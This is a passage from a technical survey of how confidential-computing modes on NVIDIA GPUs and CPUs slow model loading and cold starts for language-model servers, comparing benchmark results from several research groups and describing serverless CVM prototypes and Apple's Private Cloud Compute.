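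The difference could change which stage of loading is slowest. In the earlier example, reading the 15.2 GB model from disk took 3.1 seconds and decrypting the file on one core took 2.7 seconds. Copying takes 1.3 seconds at 11.3 GB per second, so it could overlap completely with the other two stages, but at 4 GB per second it takes 3.8 seconds and becomes the slowest stage.

### The fixed cost of each copy

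Small copies are much less efficient because part of the time doesn't depend on their size. Asad and Grunseid measured this on one B200. The middle column below converts their rates into time per copy:

| Copy size | Time per copy | Rate | Share of one CPU core spent on encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.03 ms | 0.13 GB/s | 9% |
| 64 KB | 0.04 ms | 1.86 GB/s | 9% |
| 256 KB | 0.05 ms | 4.93 GB/s | 28% |
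| 1 MB | 0.15 ms | 7.21 GB/s | 50% |
| 16 MB | 1.8 ms | 9.41 GB/s | 75% |
| 64 MB | 7.0 ms | 9.64 GB/s | 77% |

In these results, a copy takes roughly 35 microseconds plus 0.1 milliseconds per megabyte. Asad and Grunseid attribute 3 to 6 of the fixed 35 microseconds to setting up the cipher.

In Yin and Wang's direct test, copying 32 bytes from the GPU to the CPU took 40 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 17 in ordinary mode. The confidential-mode time is close to the 31 microseconds implied by Asad and Grunseid's rate for 4 KB copies. Yin and Wang also estimate a fixed overhead of about 330 microseconds per copy, which seems to contradict these figures, but they inferred it from a profile of vLLM while it served requests.

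The vLLM profile also shows that the 330 microseconds can't apply to every copy. A call took 31 microseconds when vLLM copied data into memory it had already set aside. It took 1,389 microseconds, or 44 times as long as in ordinary mode, when it also had to allocate memory. Serving didn't speed up when Yin and Wang changed the code to reuse its buffers, so allocation may not be the cause. The longer calls may have included time waiting for earlier work on the GPU. A direct trace of the driver would settle this, but Yin and Wang say they have not done one.

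Model loading time hardly depends on which figure is right. Qwen3-32B has 707 tensors, so if the loader copies each one in a single call, the fixed overhead adds up to 0.02 seconds at 35 microseconds per call and 0.23 seconds at 330. This overhead would matter only if a loader split the weights into hundreds of thousands of small pieces.

### Streams, threads and contexts

Yin and Wang found that CUDA streams give no benefit in confidential mode. Streams are queues of GPU work that can overlap, and CUDA programs normally use them to run several copies at once. A loader might try this if one copy runs at 11 GB per second. In Yin and Wang's multi-stream test, large copies in confidential mode stayed at 4.9 to 5.0 GB per second however many streams they used. Using 16 streams instead of one cut the average time for a small copy from 17 to 13 microseconds in ordinary mode, but only from 40 to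 39 in confidential mode.

More CPU threads can make copying slower. When Asad and Grunseid increased the number of threads from one to four, the copy rate stayed at 10.2 GB per second. It fell to 7.8 with eight threads and 5.4 with 16. They conclude that only about one core's worth of encryption runs at a time for each GPU, and that operators should spread the work over more GPUs instead of more threads.

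That advice is too restrictive, because Yin and Wang's thread test used only one CUDA context. They also tried several contexts on the same GPU. On an RTX Pro 6000, the combined rate rose from about 5 GB per second with one context to about 35 GB per second with 24 contexts. Separate processes, each with its own context, raised it from 10 to 35 GB per second. On the B300, the best multi-process result was 34.2 GB per second, or 62% of the ordinary speed. One GPU can therefore use more than one core's worth of encryption if the program has several contexts.

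The two papers also seem to disagree about whether encryption limits the speed. Asad and Grunseid report that one core can encrypt at most 13.9 GB per second, and their copies ran at 72% of that. Yin and Wang argue that cipher speed is not the limit. When they disabled the processor's widest encryption instructions, the combined rate in both directions fell by only 3.4%. But that test started at 40.4 GB per second, far more than one context can manage, so it must have used several. With only one context, a faster cipher might still help. NVIDIA recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer, which encrypts faster on recent processors, and says that systems with bounce buffers benefit most.

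Extra contexts take time to create, and their number is limited. NVIDIA's release notes for the first confidential Hopper software list a maximum of 18 contexts, because the GPU has a limited number of secure copy channels. The limit must be higher on newer systems, since Yin and Wang used at least 24, but NVIDIA says only that it depends on the GPU and the system configuration. Each of the engine's own processes also needs a context, so a loader can't safely use all the available contexts.

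For many models, the extra contexts take more time to set up and remove than they save. Eight take 9.4 seconds. Even if they raised the copy rate from 11.3 to 34.2 GB per second, only models larger than about 160 GB would load faster overall. A server can avoid the problem by creating the contexts while it does other work.

Models spread over several GPUs load partly in parallel anyway, because the engine normally runs one process per GPU. If eight GPUs each received 10 GB per second, a 1 TB model would take 12.5 seconds to copy instead of 100. None of the three studies reports the combined loading rate for eight GPUs, which would depend on whether the CPU has enough free cores and memory bandwidth for encryption.

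Loaders also have to change how they overlap copying with other work. Ordinarily, a program can start a copy from pinned memory and read the next file while the copy runs. Yin and Wang found that in confidential mode the same call blocks the CPU thread until the copy finishes, even when the program requests an asynchronous copy. A loader that reads, decrypts and copies in one thread therefore does these steps one after another. Moving the copying to a separate worker thread restores the overlap but does not make the copies faster.

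### Pinned and pageable memory

Programmers normally use pinned memory for fast copies, but Verma and Drean found that it can be slower than pageable memory in confidential mode. On their B300, the speed of pinned copies fell from 55.7 to between 4 and 11 GB per second, while that of pageable copies fell only from 19.2 to 15.0. Pinned copies slowed by a similar proportion on Hopper. The inference engine TensorRT-LLM already uses pageable memory in place of some of its pinned memory in confidential mode.

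Verma and Drean guess that NVIDIA has not optimised the pinned path for confidential mode, but say that only NVIDIA can say for certain. NVIDIA's documents suggest another possibility. The GPU can't read the CVM's protected memory directly, so pinning loses its usual purpose. The release notes for the first Hopper software listed functions that use pinned memory as unsupported and pointed to unified memory, which the driver moves between the CPU and the GPU automatically. For one multi-GPU Hopper mode, NVIDIA says that memory allocated as pinned shows up as managed, another name for unified memory.

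If the same happens on Blackwell, a program that requests pinned memory gets unified memory instead, and the driver does extra work for each transfer. This would also explain why Asad and Grunseid say confidential guests don't support pinned buffers, even though other groups report results for such buffers. Nobody has tested this explanation.

The pageable result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Verma and Drean mostly ran each test once, and their company, Tinfoil, sells confidential AI hosting. Their rate of 15.0 GB per second is also above the 13.9 GB per second that Asad and Grunseid give as the most one core can encrypt. Tinfoil's processor may be faster, or the pageable path may use more than one core. An operator can easily try both pageable and pinned memory. At 15.0 GB per second, the 15.2 GB model would take about one second to copy, compared with nearly four seconds at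 the lowest pinned rate.

### The GPT-OSS-120B loading experiment

Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, an openly published OpenAI model, into vLLM on two kinds of confidential GPU. The weights came in 15 files and filled 59 GiB, or 63.4 GB. The rates below are the file size divided by the B300 time:

| Loader | B300 | RTX Pro 6000 | Rate on B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's default Safetensors loader | 287.1 s | 287.4 s | 0.22 GB/s |
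| The same loader with eight threads | 56.8 s | 66.8 s | 1.1 GB/s |
| fastsafetensors | 36.3 s | 36.8 s | 1.7 GB/s |
| A pool of eight CUDA contexts | 20.0 s | 20.5 s | 3.2 GB/s |
| The same pool, prepared in advance | 8.4 s | 8.8 s | 7.6 GB/s |

Using eight threads made loading five times faster. Extra threads don't speed up the encrypted copy within one context, so the default loader must have spent most of its time on other work, such as reading files and preparing tensors. Using fastsafetensors, a loader designed to load Safetensors files onto the GPU faster, saved another 20 seconds. Together, these two general-purpose improvements account for 90% of the total saving.

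Yin and Wang then wrote a loader for confidential mode. It works as follows:

1. The loader creates eight worker contexts on the GPU, each with its own staging memory.
2. The workers divide the files among themselves and copy them to the GPU in parallel.
3. The loader copies the data within GPU memory to assemble the tensors that vLLM expects.
4. The loader removes the worker contexts.

The assembly step ran at 27 to 33 GB per second on the RTX Pro 6000. At that speed, it would add about two seconds for this model if it didn't overlap with the other steps.

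Creating the eight contexts took 5.2 seconds, allocating their staging memory took 0.3, and removing the contexts took 3.9. Together these took 9.4 seconds, nearly half of the 20.0-second load. The fastest version creates the contexts before vLLM requests any weights and removes them in the background afterwards. This saved 11.6 seconds, 2.2 more than the 9.4 it was meant to hide. Yin and Wang label the fastest run "warm", so data left in memory from an earlier run may also have helped.

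Even if the server prepares the contexts in advance, it still has to do the work. A newly booted server has to wait for attestation before creating the pool. It could then create the pool while the engine initialises (17.2 seconds in Kim and colleagues' cold start) and remove it during compilation. Both stages need the CPU, so some of the 9.4 seconds could reappear as slower initialisation or compilation.

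Yin and Wang also tried a version of the loader that created new contexts for each file, which took 253.7 seconds. They attribute this to the time spent creating and removing contexts. But even rebuilding all eight contexts for each of the 15 files would account for only 141 seconds, so something else in that version must also have been slow.

The fastest result doesn't show that a loader needs several contexts either. Its rate of 7.6 GB per second is less than a quarter of the 34.2 GB per second that Yin and Wang measured as the maximum for multiple processes, although they say it approaches that maximum. It is also below the 11.3 GB per second that one context reached in their copying test. At that speed, copying the whole model would take 5.6 seconds, so a loader with one context might match the 8.4-second result if it read and prepared the weights fast enough. An operator could try that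 first, since it avoids the pool.

### Is the 34-fold difference the price of confidentiality?

With confidential mode on for both, the default loader took 34 times as long as the fastest one. This comparison shows how much a better loader can help, but not how much time confidential mode adds. In their abstract, however, Yin and Wang attribute the slowdown to the confidential link, and in their conclusion they list it among the losses caused by confidential mode.

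Confidential mode adds only 4.5 seconds to the copy itself. The model would take 1.1 seconds to copy at the ordinary rate of 55.5 GB per second, and 5.6 seconds with one context in confidential mode. The fixed overhead of each copy is unlikely to explain the other 281 seconds of the default load. Even at 330 microseconds each, it would take about 850,000 copies, averaging 74 KB, to fill that time.

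Some of the 281 seconds could still be due to confidential mode. The virtual disk's bounce buffer may slow reading. Accepting 63 GB of new memory would take about 25 seconds at the 0.4 seconds per gigabyte that Misono and colleagues measured on TDX. Copy calls that block the CPU thread could also prevent the loader from overlapping its steps.

Comparisons with ordinary hardware give mixed evidence. Kim and colleagues' loading stage ran at about 2.2 GB per second. At that rate GPT-OSS-120B would load in 29 seconds, which suggests that something about Yin and Wang's setup was unusually slow. But Kim and colleagues tested much smaller models, and GPT-OSS-120B may simply take longer to prepare. In a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *Setting up vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT on two DGX Sparks*, a user reports that vLLM took about 12 minutes to load the same model and accept requests. The post doesn't mention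 confidential mode. This is only weak evidence that the model loads slowly on ordinary hardware too, because the Sparks are small desktop machines and the time includes starting the engine.

Measuring how much time confidential mode adds to a default load would require running the same loaders on the same machine with the mode off. Yin and Wang did this for their copying and serving tests, but their list of experiments includes loader runs only with the mode on. The paper has no appendix with further runs, and it cites no loading run with the mode off from the repository of raw results it mentions. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) repeats the 287.1 and 8.4 second figures but doesn't add such a run either. Without that test, the added time could be anything from a few seconds to several minutes.

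Like the partition timings, the B300 results are single runs, made on hardware that Supermicro provided. The RTX Pro 6000 tests included more repeated runs, and the similar times on the two systems make a measurement error less likely. The paper reports that every loader's times matched within 5%, but with eight threads the RTX Pro 6000 took 18% longer. The default times differ by only 0.1% between machines with different processors, which is surprisingly little for single runs.

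Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells confidential AI hosting, and the company's post uses the 8.4 seconds to argue that such hosting can scale up quickly. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so all three groups have a commercial interest in the technology. Their measurements are still worth considering, and several make confidential mode look slow, but this interest is a reason to be careful with the 8.4 seconds. That time is the best run of a loader that Phala built and would not include creating the contexts. It also leaves out decrypting the stored file, which would take another 11 seconds on one core at the rate Zhu and colleagues measured.

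### What TEE-IO would remove

With TEE-IO, hardware at each end of the PCIe link would encrypt the traffic, so the CPU would no longer have to encrypt each piece and place it in a bounce buffer. Intel calls its version TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO. According to Gu and colleagues, the CVM admits a GPU in four steps:

1. The host contacts the GPU's security manager and starts attestation.
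2. A trusted component on the CPU side checks the GPU's identity and measurements.
3. The CVM receives the evidence and decides whether to accept the GPU.
4. The hardware that controls devices' access to memory lets the GPU reach that CVM's protected memory.

If the encrypted link ran at the ordinary copying speed, TEE-IO would load GPT-OSS-120B about 4.5 seconds faster than one context at 11.3 GB per second, and the 15.2 GB model about one second faster. It would also free most of a CPU core during loading. Asad and Grunseid expect TEE-IO to make fast pinned copies possible, in which case loaders would have little need for a pool of contexts. The server would still have to boot, pass attestation, get its key and decrypt the stored file, and TEE-IO alone would not fix a loader that spends minutes reading files and preparing tensors.

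Hardware support for TEE-IO is ahead of software support. Gu and colleagues expect Blackwell GPUs to support it, but NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used bounce buffers for all encrypted transfers on Hopper and Blackwell. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added the kernel's first code for PCIe link encryption and device authentication.

That code is only the start of what Linux needs. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, lists four phases: encrypting the link, letting a CVM lock and accept a device, giving the device direct access to protected memory, and attesting the device. The third phase would speed up copying. Kardashevskiy's changes, proposed for AMD processors in late February, belong to the second phase.

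Intel's support was at an earlier stage. In March, Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, proposed link encryption for TDX, aiming for Linux 7.1, a target Xu called "quite aggressive". In May, Linux developers merged a small preparatory change into their TDX development branch (Gao (2026), in *[tip: x86/tdx] coco/tdx-host*). It creates a virtual device, tdx_host, which TDX Connect will later use to manage trusted hardware, according to *[PATCH v10 06/25] coco/tdx-host*.

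In June, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the hardware and driver support needed for TEE-IO was not yet shipping for their B200 system, and Verma and Drean called TEE-IO a future improvement. An operator planning a server at the end of 2026 should therefore allow for the bounce buffer unless the suppliers of the CPU platform, operating system and GPU driver all confirm that their versions support TEE-IO together.

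## Whole-system prototypes for serverless functions and model switching

Timings of single stages don't show how slow loading affects a service under traffic. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on an H100 that kept switching between three language models. The server handled 45–70% more requests with confidential mode off, although the GPU processed each batch equally fast in both modes. Other researchers have built complete confidential systems that start functions in milliseconds, but these run only on CPUs.

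### Three models on one GPU

The server was a virtual machine with one 80 GB H100. It held one model at a time and switched between Llama-3.1-8B (16.1 GB), Gemma-7B (17.1 GB) and Granite-7B (27.0 GB). Granite's file is larger, probably because it stores each parameter in four bytes instead of two.

Each model had its own request queue. Each test lasted 20 minutes, and every answer was 50 tokens long. The researchers tried three traffic patterns with the same average rate: irregular gaps between requests, bursts separated by idle periods, and a gradual rise and fall. They set deadlines of 40, 60 or 80 seconds, which would suit background work such as reading invoices better than a chatbot.

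They also compared four scheduling policies:

| Policy | When the scheduler runs a batch |
|---|---|
| Best Batch | When the queue reaches the batch size that gave the highest throughput in earlier tests |
| Best Batch + Timer | As above, or when a request has waited too long |
| Select Batch + Timer | When the queue reaches a size chosen from the arrival rate and the deadline, or when a request has waited too long |
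| Best Batch + Partial Batch + Timer | As Best Batch + Timer, but the scheduler also runs any waiting requests for the loaded model before switching |

Select Batch + Timer gave the lowest latency because it ran smaller batches more often. The other three policies had higher throughput. Whatever the traffic pattern, latency was 20–30% lower with confidential mode off. The share of requests that met the deadline depended on how long the deadline was:

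| Deadline | Confidential mode on | Confidential mode off |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 50% | 70% |
| 60 seconds | 70% | 85% |
| 80 seconds | Over 90% | Over 90% |

The researchers timed model loading separately, including the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and GPU memory allocation, but not PyTorch startup. They call loading times "significantly higher" in confidential mode but do not state them in the text. Unloading took at most 0.01 seconds in either mode.

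### How slow loading reduces throughput

Switching models reduces capacity in the same way as startup does, because the GPU can't answer requests in the meantime. Suppose that each batch takes *B* seconds to process and that loading and other gaps take *L* seconds. The GPU then works for this fraction of the time:

*U* = *B* / (*L* + *B*)

If the GPU completes *r* requests per second while it is working, its overall throughput is *r* × *U*. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues found the same *r* in both modes, so throughput had to fall in proportion to *U*. Their results fit this, since *U* was about 50% higher with confidential mode off, close to the 45–70% difference in throughput.

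The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much longer loading took. The GPU worked less than half the time in both modes. If *U* fell from 45% in ordinary mode to 30% in confidential mode, loading and other gaps rose from 1.2 to 2.3 seconds per second of processing. For any *U* below 50% in ordinary mode, the gaps would have been 1.5 to 2 times as long in confidential mode, assuming equal batch sizes. Loading alone may have slowed by more, since the gaps included time spent waiting for requests.

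Copy speeds fell by much more than this in the microbenchmarks, typically to a fifth of the ordinary rate. Loading probably slowed less because copying is only part of it, and both kinds of server also have to read files and prepare tensors.

Slow loading can reduce throughput in another way, by forcing the scheduler to use smaller batches. Select Batch limits the batch size as follows:

largest batch = arrival rate × (deadline − time to load and process)

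For a model that receives two requests per second with a 40-second deadline, the batch limit is 60 requests if loading and processing take 10 seconds, and 40 if they take 20. Smaller batches mean more model switches for the same number of requests, and each switch adds another load.

The 45–70% difference probably doesn't apply to every deadline. The paper plots throughput for the 40-second deadline. With an 80-second deadline, both modes finished over 90% of requests in time, so a difference that large is unlikely.

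The three models total 60 GB, so they would have fitted on the GPU together, though this would have left less memory for batches. An operator with only these models could avoid most of the switching. The results matter more for a service with dozens of models, most of them rarely used.

The experiment also covers only part of a confidential cold start. The VM ran throughout, so no request waited for boot or attestation, and the paper doesn't mention decrypting stored weights. The software dates from 2024, and a faster loader would probably narrow the gap. Even so, this is the best available evidence of what slow loading in confidential mode does to a service that shares a GPU between models.

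### Encrypting weights before the GPU needs them

An earlier system, *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024), tried to hide swapping delays by encrypting data in advance. To study models that don't fit in GPU memory, the team ran OPT-66B, which needs 132 GB, on an 80 GB H100 using FlexGen, an engine that keeps some layers in CPU memory and copies them to the GPU as needed. Throughput fell by up to 88.2% with confidential mode on. FlexGen used about 64 GB per second of the link's capacity in ordinary mode and about 6 GB per second in confidential mode.

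A model that fits on the GPU can have the same problem under heavy load. With OPT-30B (60 GB), vLLM was about equally fast in both modes at low request rates. At higher rates it ran out of GPU memory and began moving its KV cache to the CPU and back. The GPU then sat idle waiting for the CPU to encrypt that data.

PipeLLM works as follows:

1. It observes the order in which the engine swaps blocks of data and predicts which ones will come next. FlexGen goes through the layers in order, and vLLM follows simple queue rules, so both are easy to predict.
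2. It encrypts the predicted blocks while the GPU is still computing.
3. When the engine requests a block, PipeLLM checks that it has encrypted the right one and sends it.
4. If the prediction was wrong, it tries to reuse the blocks it has already encrypted.

Reusing encrypted blocks is difficult because the link's counter advances with every transfer, and each block is valid only at the counter value used to encrypt it. One wrong guess can make all later blocks useless. PipeLLM handles this by reordering requests or sending dummy transfers that advance the counter.

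PipeLLM's methods kept the throughput loss below 19.6% for models with 13 to 175 billion parameters, without changes to the engines. Better timing alone can't explain this result for FlexGen, which needs weights about ten times faster than the ordinary encrypted copy can deliver them. PipeLLM must also have encrypted on several cores at once.

The method would help less with a first cold start. The order of the layers is known, but the GPU has no earlier work to overlap with the encryption, and the server has to wait for its session keys.

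Encrypting weights in advance is better suited to model switching, because the GPU is busy with one model while the next waits. If the next model is known, a scheduler could encrypt that model's weights during the current batch. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues did not try this, though they list better scheduling as future work.

Later research has added little about PipeLLM's performance. The 2026 survey *LLMs in Cloud* describes PipeLLM's method but doesn't test it, so the figures still depend on the developers' own experiments on a single H100 server.

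### Starting functions inside a running CVM

Three research prototypes each boot one CVM in advance and run many cloud functions inside it, instead of booting a CVM for every call.

All three keep template processes, called zygotes, that have already loaded a language runtime such as Python's and its libraries. To start a function, the system forks a zygote, which creates a new process that shares the zygote's memory. The system copies a page of memory only when the new process writes to it (copy-on-write). Forking takes milliseconds because the system doesn't have to load and hash the libraries again.

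The prototypes differ in how they keep functions apart. *Wallet*, by Sabanic, Misono and colleagues, describes a newer version of the system that Sabanic and colleagues first called Hacher. Wallet uses a feature of AMD processors that divides a CVM into privilege levels. A small trusted monitor runs at the highest level, functions run below it, and Linux runs at the lowest. Linux can pass requests to the functions, but it can't read their memory.

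CoFunc, the system by Shi and colleagues, splits each container in two. The function runs inside the CVM on a microkernel, a minimal operating system of about 20,000 lines of code. A matching "shadow" container outside the CVM uses the host's ordinary Linux to manage processor time, memory limits, files and network access. Because the host is untrusted, the function encrypts its network data and checks the hash of every file it loads.

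In Reducio, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, Linux runs inside the CVM and does the forking itself, but a monitor checks its work:

1. Linux tells the monitor that it is about to fork a process.
2. It declares each page that the parent and child will share.
3. The monitor checks that only related processes share these pages, at the same addresses, and that neither can write to them.
4. At the end, the monitor checks that the parent and child have the same number of protected pages. It won't let the child run otherwise.

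Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this makes Reducio easier to deploy than Wallet and CoFunc, which both need changes to the host's software. Wallet also relies on AMD's privilege levels, which ties it to AMD processors.

Each system attests its base software once and then checks only what is new:

| System | Checked once and reused | Checked at each start or call | Start from a ready template |
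|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet | The monitor, each template and each function's code | The input and output | 10 ms |
| CoFunc | The microkernel and each template | The function's own code | Under 17 ms |
| Reducio | The monitor and whatever the template has loaded | Anything the template lacks | About 10 ms for the fork |

### How much time the prototypes save

Compared with booting a CVM, Wallet cut cold-start latency by an average of 85% when it still had to load the template and 93% when the template was ready. The median cold start fell from 21.25 seconds to 1.57 and 0.02 seconds, respectively. These figures exclude the roughly 12 seconds it takes to set up Wallet's CVM before any request arrives.

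They also leave out the time to hash the software, which was about 1.1 seconds for a 60 MB template. Adding this to the median of 1.57 seconds would still leave Wallet about 87% faster than a CVM boot. But hashing the largest template, which was 691 MB, would take over 12 seconds at the same speed. The prototype doesn't use the processor's hash instructions, so a finished product should hash much faster.

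Sabanic and colleagues also simulated 100 machines handling 4.1 million function calls over 30 minutes, based on records from Microsoft's Azure Functions service. The median delay was 489 seconds with one CVM per function, 1.3 seconds with ordinary VMs and 0.005 seconds with Wallet. A CVM took only 2.2 times as long to boot as an ordinary VM, but that was enough to overload the machines and make requests queue for minutes. When machines are near full capacity, a modest increase in startup time can therefore greatly increase waiting time.

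Shi and colleagues tested 28 functions. On average, CoFunc was 44 times faster than Kata's standard CVM containers on TDX, and 12 times faster than an optimised version on SEV. The speedup on TDX ranged from 1.06 to 215 times, because avoiding a CVM boot saves about the same time whether the function runs for milliseconds or minutes. Compared with ordinary containers, CoFunc was 13% slower on TDX and 8% slower on SEV.

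Reducio aims to save memory rather than time. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that templates for just 21 Python functions filled about 5 GB. Their system therefore keeps templates at three stages:

- with only basic system libraries (about 2 MB)
- with a language as well (about 9 MB)
- with everything that one function needs (25 to over 700 MB)

It predicts when each function will next run and keeps a full template only when that seems worthwhile. This used 64% less memory than keeping every function ready. Typical latency rose by 19%, from 322 to 384 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% of calls took at least 8.4 seconds instead of 2.7. With each function weighted equally, average latency rose from 500 to 1,208 milliseconds. Users of rarely called functions therefore experience most of the added delay, and a model service that saved memory this way would probably have the same problem with its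 less popular models.

### The security cost of sharing a CVM

The processor keeps functions apart when each has its own CVM, but functions in a shared CVM depend on software for that isolation. A serious flaw in CoFunc's microkernel could therefore expose every function that runs on it. The functions also share one memory key, so an attacker who extracted it could read all of their memory.

Sharing a CVM also makes it easier for one function to extract data from another through side channels, such as small differences in memory access time. CoFunc reduces this risk by giving each customer separate templates and by clearing some of the processor's internal state before starting a function. Wallet creates a new process for each user so that none of the previous user's data remains. Its developers formally verified its attestation protocol, but this doesn't prove that the monitor's code is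 free of bugs.

Reducio forbids a process from forking once it starts handling a user's input, because a template could otherwise pass one user's private data to the next user.

Sharing protected memory predates these CVM systems. *TEEMATE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lets several containers share an enclave, a memory region protected by Intel's older SGX technology. Functions responded at least 4.5 times faster than with separate enclaves. However, the design assumes that the software inside the enclave has no exploitable flaws.

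Sharing adds less risk for a company that serves only its own models, because an ordinary inference engine already processes many users' prompts in the same program. The added risk is far greater when competing model owners share a server, because each would have to trust the operator's isolation software, as well as the processor, with its decrypted weights.

### Fewer warm instances fit in memory

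Keeping CVMs ready in advance takes more memory than keeping ordinary VMs ready. A host can deduplicate the memory of ordinary VMs by storing only one copy of pages that are identical across them. This doesn't work for CVMs because each uses its own encryption key, so identical pages look different to the host.

Niroula and colleagues measured the effect with three functions: a trivial "hello world" program and two versions of the image-recognition model ResNet. They ran each function in four VMs at once and recorded the total memory in gigabytes:

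| Function | Ordinary VMs with deduplication | Ordinary VMs without it | CVMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello world | 2.3 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 8 |
| ResNet-152 | 4 | 9.2 | 10 |

CVMs needed more than twice as much memory as ordinary VMs with deduplication, mostly because the CVMs couldn't share pages. The rest of the difference is there because the host can't easily reclaim memory that a CVM has stopped using. An operator who already turns deduplication off, for example to prevent timing attacks between customers, would need only 9–18% more memory for CVMs.

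For ResNet-152, the first ordinary VM used about 2 GB and each further one added about 0.7 GB. If that trend continued, 10 GB would hold about 13 warm ordinary VMs but only four CVMs. With fewer warm instances, more requests would need a cold start. Niroula and colleagues draw the same conclusion, but they did not run a traffic test to measure the increase.

Other measurements also show higher memory use with confidential VMs, but the size of the increase varies. Shi and colleagues estimate that 500 cached microVMs would need 42.5 GB with SEV and 12.5 GB without it. Sabanic and colleagues report about 168 GB for 500 functions in full CVMs and 8.5 GB in microVMs. The second comparison overstates the effect of encryption because the two kinds of VM also run different software.

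Running several copies of a function inside one VM recovers the lost memory. Four copies of ResNet-152 run this way needed only 2.9 GB, less than four ordinary VMs use with deduplication. Niroula and colleagues recommend this only for copies of the same function that trust each other.

The number of GPUs usually limits how many model servers can stay warm before memory does, because each confidential GPU belongs to a single CVM. Memory could still limit how many models a server keeps ready to load. If eight CVMs on one host each kept a copy of the same 15.2 GB model, the copies would take up 122 GB. Ordinary servers could share one copy, as they do in CAIRN.

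### Which techniques would work with a GPU

Forking could shorten the CPU portion of a cold start. A CVM could keep a template process with the engine's Python libraries already loaded, which vLLM otherwise imports twice. If all the processes belonged to one model owner, ordinary Linux forking would be enough, without a special monitor.

The template would have to stop before it initialised CUDA, because a forked process can't use its parent's CUDA context. Each new engine process would therefore need its own context and secure copy channels. Copy-on-write could let several processes share decrypted weights in the CVM's memory, but the server would still have to copy the weights to the GPU.

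A snapshot could save more time. A host can save a running ordinary VM to disk and restore it later instead of booting a new one, but Shi and colleagues note that SEV and TDX don't support this for CVMs. They expect it would be slow even with support, because the hardware would have to measure and encrypt the memory again. Sabanic and colleagues also consider snapshots impractical for confidential functions.

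Snapshot tools for ordinary servers can save a CUDA program's GPU memory and restore it later, which could avoid repeating compilation and graph capture. In confidential mode, the data would have to cross the encrypted link when saved and again when restored. At about 10 GB per second, restoring 20 GB would take two seconds, much less than the 24.4 seconds that compilation took in the ordinary cold start. None of the prototypes does this. A restored program would also need valid session keys and matching counters, so existing snapshot tools may not work in confidential mode.

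Two CVMs can't share a confidential GPU, but Yin and Wang's tests showed that several processes inside one CVM can. A server could therefore keep several small models in GPU memory and switch between them without loading anything.

This works best when one company owns all the models. The monitors in Wallet and Reducio control access to CPU memory but not GPU memory. Both treat the CVM's Linux as untrusted, yet NVIDIA's driver normally runs inside Linux and handles the GPU's session keys, so a GPU version would need to protect the driver from the rest of the operating system. CoFunc leaves device drivers to the host, which must never have access to those keys, so it would need a trusted GPU driver inside the CVM. Adding one would greatly enlarge the small body of code that makes CoFunc attractive.

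Two smaller findings could help any confidential model server. One is that page size matters on TDX as well as on AMD processors. At the speeds Shi and colleagues measured, adding memory for 15.2 GB of weights would take about three seconds with 2 MB pages and nearly a minute with 4 KB pages.

The other concerns idle processor cores. Each time a core in a CVM goes idle, it triggers one of the slow exits to the host. Niroula and colleagues ran an image-recognition function whose cores went idle very often, and it took 348 milliseconds in a CVM compared with 201 in an ordinary VM. When they set idle cores to keep spinning, the times fell to 32 milliseconds in the CVM and 31 in the ordinary VM. An inference engine also uses many threads while it starts, so the setting is worth testing, although spinning cores waste processor time that other programs could use.

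No published system appears to combine these techniques into a confidential serverless platform for language models. Shi and colleagues leave GPU workloads to future work, and Ramaswamy and colleagues assume that functions use only CPUs. *EnclaveX* serves a language model on a confidential GPU, but its performance tests cover a model that is already running. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues come closest with their model switching, but their server never has to scale up from zero. Nobody seems to have reported the total time from a request's arrival, when no CVM is running, to the first token from an encrypted model.

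## What operators of deployed services document

Apple and Google run confidential AI services for the public, and both check a server before any user's request reaches it, so users should rarely have to wait for a boot or a full attestation. Both companies document how they secure these services in much more detail than how long a server takes to start.

### Apple's own servers

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for Apple Intelligence features that need a larger model than a phone or laptop can run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers, called nodes, built around Apple's own chips. The entire node runs a hardened operating system derived from iOS instead of hosting a CVM, and a security processor called the Secure Enclave protects its keys. The nodes have no NVIDIA GPU, so they need no GPU session keys or bounce buffer.

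Apple inspects each node long before it handles user requests. It takes high-resolution images of the components at the factory, seals the server and checks it again at the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. It then issues a certificate for the node's keys. Apple therefore can't add new hardware within minutes when traffic suddenly rises, so it needs to have certified nodes already.

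The user's device makes its own check when it needs PCC:

1. The load balancer sends the device a list of the nodes most likely to be ready.
2. The device checks each node's certificate.
3. It compares the node's attested software measurements with a public log of releases.
4. It encrypts the request so that only nodes that pass can open it.

Choosing among nodes that are "most likely to be ready" suggests that Apple keeps a pool of them running instead of starting one for each request.

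Apple owns both the model and the nodes, so it has no separate operator to hide the weights from. It uses the mechanism that protects system files on a Mac to protect the model files against tampering. The startup overhead is therefore closer to that of dm-verity's hash checks than to that of key release and decryption.

Apple's Secure Enclave creates new random keys for a node's data volume at every reboot, which makes everything already on that volume unreadable. ConductAtlas's copy of the contents page of Apple's security guide mentions "cloud-distributed assets" that nodes use during a boot session. If these include the weights, a node would have to download them again after every reboot.

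Software updates probably require a reboot too, because Apple doesn't allow a node to load additional code while it runs. The new software has new measurements, and users' devices don't send data to a node running it until those measurements are in the public log. Apple can avoid an interruption by updating some nodes while the others keep serving.

The same restriction prevents nodes from compiling new code at runtime. If it also covers GPU programs, Apple's nodes must receive them already compiled and can skip compilation, the longest stage of an ordinary cold start. Other confidential servers could also skip this stage by including compiled code in an attested image, though they would need a separate build for each model and GPU type.

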